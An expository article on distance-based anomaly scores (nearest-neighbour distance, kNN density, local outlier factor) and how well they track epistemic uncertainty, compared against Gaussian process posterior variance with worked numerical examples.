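# Distance-based anomaly scores as proxies for epistemic uncertainty

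## Epistemic uncertainty and why distance to the training data is used to estimate it

A machine-learning model fits a rule to its training data and then applies that rule to new inputs, which may or may not resemble the training examples. A distance-based anomaly score is higher the farther an input lies from the training data. Practitioners use these scores to decide when to hand a case to a person or which new examples to label. When they do, they treat distance as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data.

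### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the outcome and cannot be reduced this way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of someone who has to say whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and then whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may well give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. Checking a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but no amount of study would settle the toss.

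When a model predicts a label from an input, aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain even with the best possible predictor. A learned predictor usually has a higher expected loss than the best one, and the difference at a given input is its *regret*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two reasons for it. The family of functions from which the learning algorithm chooses may not contain the best predictor, or the training data may be too limited or too poor to identify the best function in the family. They count both as epistemic, but more examples can remove only the second. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, stays wrong however many points it is fitted to. Distance to the training data can at most track the uncertainty due to insufficient data.

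The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on which features are held fixed. Two classes that overlap when described by a single feature may separate completely once a second is available, and uncertainty that looked irreducible then disappears. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in an algorithm that adds labelled cases to the training set when epistemic uncertainty dominates for a patient, and acquires another kind of measurement, such as a laboratory test on top of the medical record, when aleatoric uncertainty dominates. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that reducibility depends on what one defines as knowledge. In the definitions above, "more data" means more examples described by the same features.

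The distinction affects practical decisions, such as which data to label. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, consider someone who buys new labels wherever a model's total uncertainty is high. If randomness in the outcome causes most of that uncertainty, the new labels do little to reduce it and the model hardly improves.

### Unfamiliar inputs and how to test a score

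An *anomaly score* is a number that increases as inputs become less similar to the training data. One of the simplest is the distance from an input to the nearest training example.

Researchers usually test such scores on *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution from the training data. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, describe a classifier trained only on images of cows and camels. An image too blurry to tell which of the two animals it shows carries aleatoric uncertainty. An image of a screwdriver carries epistemic uncertainty, and it is far-OOD because it looks nothing like the training data, while an image of a llama would be near-OOD.

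The distance between two images' raw pixel values is a poor measure of how similar they are, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values. Researchers therefore often use a trained network's internal activations as coordinates for each input and measure distance between those. These activations are called *learned features*, or the input's *embedding*. They commonly come from the network's penultimate layer, which gives each image roughly a thousand coordinates.

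To evaluate a score, researchers mix OOD inputs with in-distribution ones and compute the *AUROC*, the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the ranking matters, so squaring a distance or taking its logarithm leaves the AUROC unchanged. A high AUROC shows that a score finds unfamiliar inputs, which is not quite the same as measuring epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, whereas whether an input is OOD does not. They regard OOD detection as a proxy task, justified "to some extent" because one expects epistemic uncertainty to be higher on OOD inputs.

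### The argument from adding data

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) argues for using distance by considering what happens when the training set grows. Epistemic uncertainty at an input x should be high while x is unseen, and should fall once x joins the training set and the model learns from it. Distance to the nearest training point moves in the same direction. If x is far from every training example, labelling it and adding it to the training set reduces its distance to zero. Inputs close to x also gain a near neighbour, and no input ends up farther from its nearest training point, because adding a point cannot increase the minimum distance.

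Aleatoric uncertainty, unlike epistemic uncertainty, should not fall as training data is added. Mukhoti and colleagues measured both by training networks on increasingly large subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset that included deliberately ambiguous digits. The density of the training data in the networks' learned features, which is high where distances are short, rose as the subsets grew. The entropy of the predicted class probabilities, their measure of aleatoric uncertainty, stayed roughly the same.

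Any estimate of epistemic uncertainty has to fall as data arrive, but this property alone does not make a score useful. One divided by the number of training examples also falls with every addition, yet it is identical for all inputs. A user needs the score to rank inputs correctly, with higher scores for inputs about which there is more left to learn. Showing that distance does this requires an account of how much can be learned about nearby inputs from a label observed at one input.

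### A case in which the link is exact

A Gaussian process contains such an account. It is a probability distribution over functions, with the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A *kernel* fixes the covariance between the values at any two inputs. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on the subject, uses as its running example the squared-exponential kernel. For two inputs at distance d, with the overall variance set to 1, this is

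k(d) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

Function values are almost the same at nearby inputs and nearly unrelated at distant ones. The *length-scale* ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the function value can change significantly.

Suppose now that someone observes the function at a single training input, without noise. Before the observation, the value at a test input has variance 1. Its covariance with the observed value is k(d). When two Gaussian variables each have variance 1, learning the value of one leaves the other with a variance of 1 minus their squared covariance. Squaring k(d) doubles the exponent, so the variance that remains, the *posterior variance*, is

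1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

The variance is zero at the training point, 0.22 at half a length-scale away, 0.63 at one length-scale and 0.98 at two. The outcome has no noise, so all of this variance is epistemic. It depends only on the distance d to the training point and rises with d, so ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by epistemic uncertainty.

Distance and variance rank points in the same order, but their sizes do not match. Increasing the distance tenfold, from 2ℓ to 20ℓ, adds less than 0.02 to the variance, which cannot exceed its value before any data arrived. Raw distance has no upper limit, and anyone who wants a probability or an error bar has to convert it.

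With more than one training point, even the order of inputs by distance only approximates their order by variance. A test input midway between two noise-free training points, each one length-scale away, has a posterior variance of 0.35. With only one of those points, the variance is 0.63, though the distance to the nearest point is the same. Noisy labels cause a different discrepancy. If the noise has variance 1, a single label at the test input itself leaves a posterior variance of 0.5, and ten labels there leave 0.09. The distance to the nearest training point falls to zero with the first label and stays there for the other nine.

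Some looser relations between the training data and the posterior variance still hold. The variance never increases as training samples are added, a property that *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) uses to tighten its bounds. *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (2019) derives an upper bound on the variance from the number of training points near the test point, which suggests that counting neighbours adds information beyond the distance to the closest one. *Posterior Covariance Structures in Gaussian Processes* (2024) finds that distance to the observed data, relative to the kernel's length-scale, still plays an important role when there are many observations. It proposes distance-based indicators for locating high-variance regions without computing the variance itself.

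### What the example assumes

The kernel supplies several things that a bare distance lacks, including a metric, which is a rule for how much each feature counts towards the distance. *Regression* applies a model to a robot arm with 21 inputs: the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints. The model has a separate length-scale for every input, set by maximising the probability it assigns to the observed outputs. Plain Euclidean distance would give all 21 inputs the same weight, even if some matter more to the outcome than others.

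The length-scale itself is another. The formula above gives the following posterior variances for the same three distances under three choices of ℓ.

| Distance to the training point | ℓ = 0.3 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

An input at distance 1 is thus almost fully determined or entirely undetermined, depending on the length-scale, which the distance does not include. *Regression* applies the same three length-scales to artificial data from a process with ℓ = 1 and a noise level of 0.1. With ℓ set to 0.3, the best-fitting noise level drops to 0.00005 and the error bars widen rapidly away from the data points. With ℓ set to 3, the fitted noise rises to 0.89, and the fit is a slow trend with a great deal of noise. A wrong length-scale can therefore make aleatoric uncertainty look epistemic, or the reverse.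 The observed outputs clearly favoured the correct length-scale, but a distance between inputs does not use them.

The kernel in the example also assumes that the function varies equally quickly everywhere, but many real quantities don't. Land prices may barely change over a kilometre of farmland and double over a kilometre of city centre, so a recorded sale one kilometre away is far more informative in the country. Epistemic uncertainty therefore differs between the two places at the same distance from the data, and no single value of ℓ can account for both.

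A Gaussian process's predictive variance is calculated without the labels. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives equations in which the observed values appear in the formula for the predicted mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the kernel and noise level are fixed, replacing every label with a random number leaves the variance unchanged. However, *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) notes that many implementations tune the kernel's settings on the observations as they come in, which makes the variance depend indirectly on the labels. An off-the-shelf distance score has no such tuning step.

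*Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016), which applies Gaussian processes to molecular simulation, describes the predicted variance as, in practice, "just a measure of the 'distance' from the training points". If the user sets the noise parameter too low, the variance near the training points is very small even though the model has overfitted them. According to the paper, the variance is still useful for diagnosing failures because it shows when an input falls in a region that the training set doesn't cover.

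Distance to the training data does not reflect what kind of model was fitted. *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually refers to uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, and the same data can leave different things undetermined in different models. For example, if a straight line is fitted to training inputs in two clusters, around −5 and +5, its position is most certain near 0, even though 0 is the point between the clusters farthest from any training example. The distance score there is wrong if the true relation is a straight line and right if the relation could bend in the gap, but the inputs alone cannot show which is the case.

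### The practical appeal

Distance remains popular largely because the alternatives require more computation. The standard comparison is the *deep ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement on an input estimates epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five networks requires five rounds of training, and all five must run on every input. Mukhoti and colleagues identify this computational load as an obstacle to using ensembles in real-life and mobile applications. A distance score needs only one trained model and no retraining. It also needs no examples of OOD inputs, and because it ignores labels, it can rank a pool of examples before they are labelled.

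A single network can detect OOD inputs about as well as an ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored inputs by the density of the training data in a single network's learned features. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.979, against 0.977 for an ensemble of five. With CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data, it was 0.913 against 0.921. However, the single network was trained with an added constraint against *feature collapse*, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same learned features.

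Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that, even after training, nearest-neighbour scores require a stored set of reference examples, and Mahalanobis scores, which compare an input with the mean and covariance of each class, add computation at test time. Estimating uncertainty from the classifier's largest output requires no extra computation, but that output often grows as inputs move far from the training data, so the estimated uncertainty falls when it should rise.

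## Nearest-neighbour distance

The nearest-neighbour score requires only the stored training inputs and a distance measure. To score a new input (the *query*), the algorithm computes the distance from the query to every stored input and returns either the largest or the mean of the k smallest distances, where the user chooses k. With k = 1, both versions give the distance to the nearest training input.

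### A worked example

Suppose the training inputs have a single feature with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Each training input is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so we leave it out and score it by its distance to the nearest of the other four. The first five rows below give these leave-one-out scores. The last two give the scores for new queries at 11 and 100, measured against all five training inputs.

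| Input | k = 1 | k = 2, largest | k = 2, mean | k = 4, largest | k = 4, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Query at 11 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Query at 100 | 90 | 97 | 93.5 | 99 | 96 |

The query at 100 scores at least 90 in every column, and a query at 1,000 would score at least 990. The score keeps growing with distance, whereas a Gaussian process's variance levels off.

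The query at 11 is harder to judge. With k = 1 it scores 1, the same as the inputs in the main group, because the training input at 10 is next to it. With k = 2 it scores 8. If the value 10 is a recording error, the low score with k = 1 is a mistake. If it is a genuine example with a reliable label, the model has learned something about inputs near 11, and the low score is reasonable.

A larger k is better when labels are noisy, because the distance to the tenth-nearest point reaches zero only once ten examples share the same input.

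### From a yes-or-no rule to a score

The method comes from research on finding unusual records in databases. Knorr and Ng (1998), in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*, objected that almost all existing statistical tests for outliers handled one variable at a time and required the user to know its distribution. They defined a record as an outlier if at least a fraction p of the data lies farther than a distance D from it. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, setting p to 0.9988 and D to 0.13σ reproduces the rule that flags values three or more standard deviations from the mean.

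Their rule works for any number of features. When Knorr and Ng applied it to ice-hockey statistics, one outlier was a player whose figures were extreme only in combination, not on any of the five measures alone. However, the user has to find a suitable D by trial and error. In the hockey examples, it ranged from about 0.45 to about 30, depending on the statistics and their units. In the data above, with p = 0.8, any D from 1 up to just under 7 makes 10 the only outlier. A smaller D makes all five values outliers, and a larger one produces no outliers.

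Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim (2000), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, also pointed out that the rule does not rank the outliers it finds. They fixed the number of neighbours, k, instead of the distance, scored each record by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and reported the records with the highest scores. Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023), in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers*, credit Angiulli and Pizzuti (2002) with the version that averages the distances to all k neighbours.

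### The link to density

The k-th distance also gives an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around a query. Let p(x) be the probability density of the training distribution at x, and draw a ball of radius r around x, small enough that the density hardly changes inside it. The probability that a random training input falls in the ball is about p(x) times the ball's volume, which is V r^d in d dimensions, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, the ball contains k of the n training inputs, a fraction k/n. Setting the two equal gives

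p(x) ≈ k / (n V r^d).

The k-nearest-neighbour density estimator dates from Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965). According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (2016), it converges to the true density wherever that density is continuous, if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero.

In the example above, V is 2 because a ball of radius r on a line is an interval of length 2r. With k = 2, the estimated density is 0.4 at 1.5, 0.025 at 11 and 0.002 at 100. The values of k, n, V and d are the same for every query, so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. Ranking queries by distance or by estimated density therefore gives the same AUROC.

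The size of the score is harder to interpret, because the formula raises the distance r to the power of the dimension d. Doubling the distance halves the estimated density in one dimension and divides it by 1,024 in ten. In a thousand dimensions, a 1% increase in distance divides the estimated density by about 21,000. The same distance can therefore correspond to very different densities in datasets of different dimensions.

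Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, identify two regions where the approximation is poor. Near the edge of the data, part of the ball covers empty space, so the estimate is too low. This is why, in the table's second column, the values 0 and 3 have a score of 2 while 1 and 2 have a score of 1, although the four values are evenly spaced. Far out in the tails, the ball is so large that the density varies greatly inside it, and the estimate falls too slowly. They show that the estimated density has an infinite integral, although a true density integrates to 1. A distant query still gets a high score, but the formula does not convert that score into a usable probability.

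Density is also an imperfect guide to epistemic uncertainty, because collecting ten times as many examples from the same distribution leaves the density unchanged but gives the model more information. With k fixed, the k-th distance does fall as data arrive, although slowly. Halving it in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many examples, or roughly a thousand times as many when d is 10. If the user instead sets k to a fixed percentage of the training set, the distance settles at the radius of a ball containing that percentage of the distribution. The score can still find unusual inputs, but adding more data no longer lowers it.

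### Choosing k

A small k makes the score noisy. The share of the distribution inside the ball varies by chance, with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√k, which is 100% for k = 1 and 10% for k = 100. A large k reduces this noise, but the ball then extends into regions where the density is different. For densities on a bounded region, Zhao and Lai bound the average error by a constant times

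(k/n)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2).

The first term comes from the size of the ball and the second from chance. The two balance when k grows in proportion to n^(2/(d+2)). If the training set becomes a million times larger, k should therefore grow by a factor of 10,000 with one feature but only 10 with ten features. This result gives k's growth rate but not its value, so practitioners use rules of thumb. *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014) reports that Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry suggested √n, which is 100 for a training set of 10,000.

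Small groups of outliers are a separate problem. If the training data above also included the value 11, all six leave-one-out scores with k = 1 would equal 1, and neither outlier would stand out. With k = 2, the values 10 and 11 would score 7 and 8, and the others would score at most 2.

Too large a k causes the opposite error. The main group in the original data has four members, so each has only three neighbours within it, and the fourth is the outlier. With k = 4, the value 0 therefore scores 10, the same as the outlier. The mean of the four distances is less sensitive to this: it is 4 for the value 0 and 8.5 for the outlier.

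A suitable k is larger than any group of anomalies but smaller than the smallest legitimate cluster. The inputs alone may not be enough to tell the two apart, since a cluster of twenty points could be faulty sensor readings or patients with a rare disease. When clusters differ greatly in density, there may be no single threshold that suits them all, a problem that relative-density scores address.

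### The cost of search

Brute-force search computes the distance from each query to all n stored inputs. With a million stored inputs and a thousand features, each query takes a billion subtractions, and the stored inputs take up 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Scoring the whole training set takes time proportional to n².

Spatial indexes reduce this cost by grouping nearby points into boxes, so that a search can skip any box too far away to contain a close neighbour. They work well with a few features and badly with many. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, reviewed published tests of such indexes and concluded that simply checking every point was faster in as few as ten dimensions. In high dimensions a single query visits almost the entire index, according to *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*

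A search for the most extreme outliers can stop early on a record, because the k-th smallest distance found so far never increases as the search examines more points. Ramaswamy and colleagues abandon a record once this distance drops below the lowest score among the current top outliers. With a fixed threshold, the search can likewise end once it finds k training points within the threshold distance, because the query's score cannot then exceed the threshold. This makes familiar queries quick to clear, but an unfamiliar one still requires a full search.

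Approximate search gives up some accuracy for speed. One common guarantee is that the distance it returns is at most 1 + ε times the true nearest-neighbour distance, for a small ε that the user chooses. This suits anomaly scoring better than retrieval, because the score depends on the distance to the neighbour, not on which neighbour it is. Errors of this size can still reorder queries whose scores are close.

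Another way to save time is to keep only a random subset of the training data. Muhr and colleagues describe a method by Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2013) that draws one sample and scores every point by its distance to the nearest member. In tests on 16 datasets, it detected anomalies better than a method that draws a new sample for each point, which needs more computation. Pang and colleagues (2015) improved on it by averaging over several samples, and tested their version on 11 datasets.

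Sampling can help detect small groups of anomalies by leaving few or none of their members in the sample. A 1% sample has a 90% chance of containing no member of a group of ten, and the nearest sampled point is typically around the hundredth-nearest point in the full data. This can be a drawback for estimating epistemic uncertainty, since the model may have learned from those ten examples even though they no longer affect the score.

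### High-dimensional inputs

As the number of features grows, distances between random points become more alike. For Euclidean distance with d independent features, the squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, so its mean grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. If each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, the distance between two random points has a standard deviation of about 19% of its mean with 10 features, 6% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

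Beyer and colleagues proved a more general version. If the spread of distances between queries and data points shrinks to zero relative to their mean, the farthest data point becomes hardly farther from the query than the nearest one. In their simulation of a million uniformly distributed points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest was around ten million in one dimension and about 4 in twenty dimensions.

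The anomaly score can still be useful despite this *concentration of distances*. The theorem concerns the distances from one query to different data points, whereas the score is used to compare different queries by the distances to their k-th nearest neighbours. An unfamiliar query may be almost equally far from all the training points and still be farther from them than a familiar query is.

High-dimensional distance detects small changes spread over many features but can miss a large change in one. Suppose the training data have 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random points then averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of 89. Shifting one feature of a query by five standard deviations, a glaring anomaly in that feature, adds only 25 on average. Shifting every feature by half a standard deviation adds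 250, even though the change would be hard to notice in any one of them. How much each feature contributes to the distance also depends on its scale.

High dimension also produces *hubs*, which are training points that appear among the k nearest neighbours of many other points. A point slightly closer than average to the centre of the data is slightly closer to most other points. When all distances are similar, this small difference is enough to put it among their nearest neighbours. A few training points then determine the scores of many queries, so one corrupted hub can affect all of those scores. Other training points, called *anti-hubs*, are not among the k nearest neighbours of any point. Muhr and colleagues cite work by Radovanović and colleagues (2015) that uses this property to detect outliers.

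Both effects depend less on the number of features than on the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the data actually vary. When Beyer and colleagues embedded points from a two-dimensional plane in spaces of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in one or two dimensions. Correlation between features was not enough to preserve this contrast. In another simulation, each feature included half the value of the one before, and the contrast disappeared almost exactly as it did with independent features.

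Beyer and colleagues examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 colour features. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were within three times the distance to the nearest one. They also note that nearest neighbours remain meaningful in clustered data if the query falls inside a cluster. For a query outside every cluster, the identity of the nearest training point may be almost arbitrary, but the distance to it can still be much larger than distances within a cluster, which is enough for an anomaly score. A trained network's activations often cluster by class, which is one reason to measure distances between them.

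### When the score provably separates anomalies

In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) give conditions under which the method is guaranteed to work. They assume that a fraction ε of the data consists of anomalies and that normal and anomalous inputs occupy separate regions. They make almost no assumptions about how the anomalies are distributed, but require the normal data to be denser in the interior of their region than near its edge. Their analysis covers both the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours.

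Under these conditions, if k/n is larger than ε and the interior is dense enough, the normal region contains a "safety zone" where every input scores lower than every anomaly. Only normal inputs near the edge of the region can score as high as an anomaly. If the normal density is bounded away from zero throughout the region and the gap to the anomalies is wide enough, the safety zone covers the whole region.

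The condition on k prevents anomalies in a small group from scoring low merely because they are close to each other. If all the anomalies are at one point and k/n is at most ε, each has k neighbours at distance zero (counting itself) and receives the lowest possible score. If the training set has no anomalies, ε = 0 and any k meets the condition.

These statements concern the true distribution, which a finite sample only approximates. Gu and colleagues bound the error in the k-th distance for the sample points and, more weakly, for future queries. Only the second bound depends on the number of features. Both require k to be a large enough share of the sample. With 10,000 examples, ten features and 95% confidence, their formulas require k to be at least about 2.6% of the sample for the first bound and 12% for the second. With 1,000 features instead of ten, the second bound does not apply at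 any k. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for scoring new inputs than for cleaning an existing dataset.

The assumption of separate regions excludes many near-OOD inputs, which can overlap with the training data in the chosen features. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023) analyses averaged k-distances under the same contamination model but measures success by AUROC, which allows for an imperfect ranking.

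Gu and colleagues set k to 3% of the sample. On more than 20,000 synthetic benchmarks, they counted a method as failing if its AUROC fell below the 99.9th percentile of a reference distribution. The mean-distance score failed on 56% of the benchmarks and the k-th distance on 58%. The best of the eleven methods, the isolation forest, failed on 55%. The benchmarks vary in difficulty by design, but even the leading methods often failed to find anomalies. On 23 real datasets, the nearest-neighbour scores and the isolation forest did not differ significantly.

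On six further datasets, the mean-distance score had an AUROC of 0.98 for the two with about 30 features, 0.56 to 0.72 for the three with 500 or 617, and 0.57 for the one with 4,970. This fits the argument about irrelevant features, though the datasets also differ in many other ways.

### Setting a threshold

To act on a score, a user needs a threshold above which the system abstains or asks for help. Distances have no natural scale, so the threshold has to be set from data. *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis) describes two standard choices. If the user expects a certain fraction of the training set to be anomalous, the threshold is the score that flags that fraction. If the training set contains only normal examples, the threshold is the highest training score.

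It is safer to set the threshold using examples from the training distribution that are not among the stored inputs. If each stored input counts as its own neighbour, all of them score zero with k = 1, and a threshold of zero would flag practically every new input. Leave-one-out scores avoid this error, but the activations of a network trained on the stored inputs may fit them more closely than new ones.

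Suppose the user scores 99 held-out examples and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. If a new input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, assuming no ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any k, any metric and any number of features, even if the score is a poor one.

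The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 examples, the actual rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With 999 examples and the threshold at the 950th-lowest score, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. The guarantee no longer holds if ordinary inputs change over time, as when a hospital replaces its scanner.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over inputs. If 5% of patients belong to a group with few training examples, the system could flag all of them and nobody else, and still have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

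The false-alarm rate does not determine how many OOD inputs the system catches. At a threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate, a random score would also catch 5% of OOD inputs. Most alarms can be false even when the system catches every OOD input. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs are OOD and the system flags all 10, it also flags about 50 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in six is correct.

Perini and colleagues convert scores into what they call an outlier probability, (1 + t)/(2 + n), where t is the number of the n training scores that are no higher than the query's score. This puts different detectors on a common scale. However, the result is essentially a percentile, so a typical training example gets about 0.5, far above any plausible probability that it is an anomaly. The conversion also discards how far a query lies beyond the data. In the example above, queries at 100 and 1,000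 get the same value.

Percentile thresholds also fail to reflect the drop in epistemic uncertainty as the training set grows. With k fixed, the distances for ordinary inputs shrink, and so does the threshold when it is recalculated from held-out data. The system therefore still flags 5% of ordinary inputs, even if the model has learned nearly all there is to learn about them. A user who wants fewer abstentions as the model improves needs a different threshold, such as one based on the model's error rate at each distance on labelled held-out examples.

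## Local outlier factor and how it differs from nearest-neighbour distance

The same nearest-neighbour distance can be ordinary in one part of a dataset and extreme in another. Suppose the training inputs form a tight cluster at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a loose one at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. With k = 2, a query at 0.9 has a second-neighbour distance of 0.6, several times that of any point in the tight cluster. But every point in the loose cluster has a leave-one-out second-neighbour distance of 1 or 2, so any threshold low enough to flag the query also flags the whole loose cluster.

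Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, illustrate the same problem with 502 points in two dimensions: 400 in a sparse cluster, 100 in a dense one, and two outliers, one of them just outside the dense cluster. If that outlier is closer to the dense cluster than the sparse cluster's points are to each other, Knorr and Ng's fixed-distance rule cannot flag it without also flagging members of the sparse cluster. The *local outlier factor* (LOF) solves this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours.

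### The definition, step by step

The calculation has four steps, each of which uses the result of the one before.

The **k-distance** of a point o, written d_k(o), is the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour, not counting o itself. This is the same quantity as the nearest-neighbour score. It also determines the radius of each point's neighbourhood from the data, so the user does not have to choose one. If several points tie for k-th place, all of them count as neighbours.

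**Reachability distance.** The reachability distance from x to a neighbour o is

reach(x, o) = max{d_k(o), d(x, o)}.

The reachability distance of x from o is either the ordinary distance between them or the k-distance of o (the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour), whichever is larger. Within a cluster, some points are very close together by chance, and this lower limit stops them from producing very high density estimates. A larger k smooths the estimates more. The reachability distance is not symmetric, because it uses the k-distance of o and not that of x.

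**Local reachability density.** The local reachability density of x is one divided by the mean reachability distance from x to its k nearest neighbours:

lrd(x) = 1 / mean of reach(x, o).

Averaging over k neighbours makes the estimate less dependent on any single distance.

**Local outlier factor.** The last step averages the densities of the neighbours and divides by the density of x:

LOF(x) = mean of lrd(o) / lrd(x).

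The division corrects for differences in density between regions. A value near 1 means that x and its neighbours have similarly dense surroundings, and a value well above 1 means that the density around x is lower.

Local reachability density (lrd) is not a probability density, because its formula does not raise distance to the power of d, the number of features. The ratio of the true densities is roughly LOF^d, so an LOF of 1.1 corresponds to a density ratio of about 1.2 with two features and 2.6 with ten.

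### A worked example

For the query at 0.9 and k = 2, the neighbours are 0.4 and 0.3, at distances 0.5 and 0.6. Their k-distances, 0.2 and 0.1, are smaller than these distances, so the reachability distances equal the ordinary ones. The mean reachability distance is 0.55, which gives a density of 1.82. Each neighbour has a mean reachability distance of 0.15 and a density of 6.67. The LOF is 6.67/1.82, or about 3.7.

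A query at 15 has neighbours 14 and 13, at distances 1 and 2. The k-distance of 14 is 2, so the reachability distance from 15 to 14 is 2 instead of 1. The mean reachability distance is then 2, so the density is 0.5. Both neighbours have a density of 0.67, so the LOF is about 1.3.

| Query | Second-neighbour distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 31.0 |
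| 6 | 5 | 3.00 |
| 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 19 | 6 | 3.67 |

Nearest-neighbour distance and LOF rank 0.9 and 15 in opposite order. The value 15 is more than three times as unusual as 0.9 by distance but barely unusual by LOF, because the points at the ends of each cluster already have a leave-one-out LOF of 1.25.

Multiplying every distance by ten leaves LOF unchanged. The loose cluster is a copy of the tight one at ten times the scale, so a query at 19, five units beyond the loose cluster's edge, has the same LOF as a query at 0.9, half a unit beyond the tight cluster's edge. Breunig and colleagues prove general bounds on LOF that depend only on ratios of distances. LOF is at least the smallest reachability distance from x to its neighbours divided by the largest from those neighbours to their own neighbours, and at most the largest from x divided by the smallest from its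 neighbours. For the query at 0.9, the bounds are 2.5 and 6.

The bounds are far apart when an input's neighbours belong to clusters of different density, and LOF can then change abruptly. The queries at 5 and 6 both lie in the gap between the clusters, at almost the same distance from the data. LOF falls from 31 at 5 to 3 at 6 because both nearest neighbours change from points in the tight cluster to points in the loose one. The query at 6 is less anomalous by LOF than the query at 0.9, although its second-nearest neighbour is eight times as far away.

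### Which order epistemic uncertainty calls for

Which ranking is correct depends on how quickly the outcome changes as the input changes, which a Gaussian process expresses through its length-scale ℓ. The following argument is a deduction from the definitions, not an experimental result.

Suppose first that ℓ = 1 everywhere and the labels have no noise. Given all ten training points, the posterior variance is below 0.01 for the query at 0.9, 0.51 for the query at 15, and practically 1 for the query at 6. Nearest-neighbour distance ranks the three queries in the same order, but LOF ranks the query at 15 lowest.

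LOF fails most clearly in regions with few, evenly spread examples. The queries at 0.25 and 12.5 are both inside a cluster, midway between two training points, and both have an LOF of 0.83. With ℓ = 0.3 everywhere, the variance is practically zero at 0.25 and 0.88 at 12.5. The training data barely constrain the model's prediction at 12.5, but LOF classes the query as ordinary because the neighbouring training points are just as isolated.

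Now suppose the function varies ten times as fast around the tight cluster, with ℓ = 0.1 there and ℓ = 1 around the loose one. The query at 0.9 is then five length-scales from the nearest training point, and its variance rises to almost 1. The variance at 15 remains 0.51. Only LOF now ranks the two queries correctly. LOF roughly divides distance by the spacing of the training points, which has the same effect as dividing by the length-scale when the length-scale is proportional to the spacing.

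Relative density is therefore a better guide if the training data are denser where the outcome varies faster. An engineer who takes extra measurements where a material's behaviour changes quickly would produce such data. Land prices may be another example, since sales are more frequent in cities, where prices also change over shorter distances.

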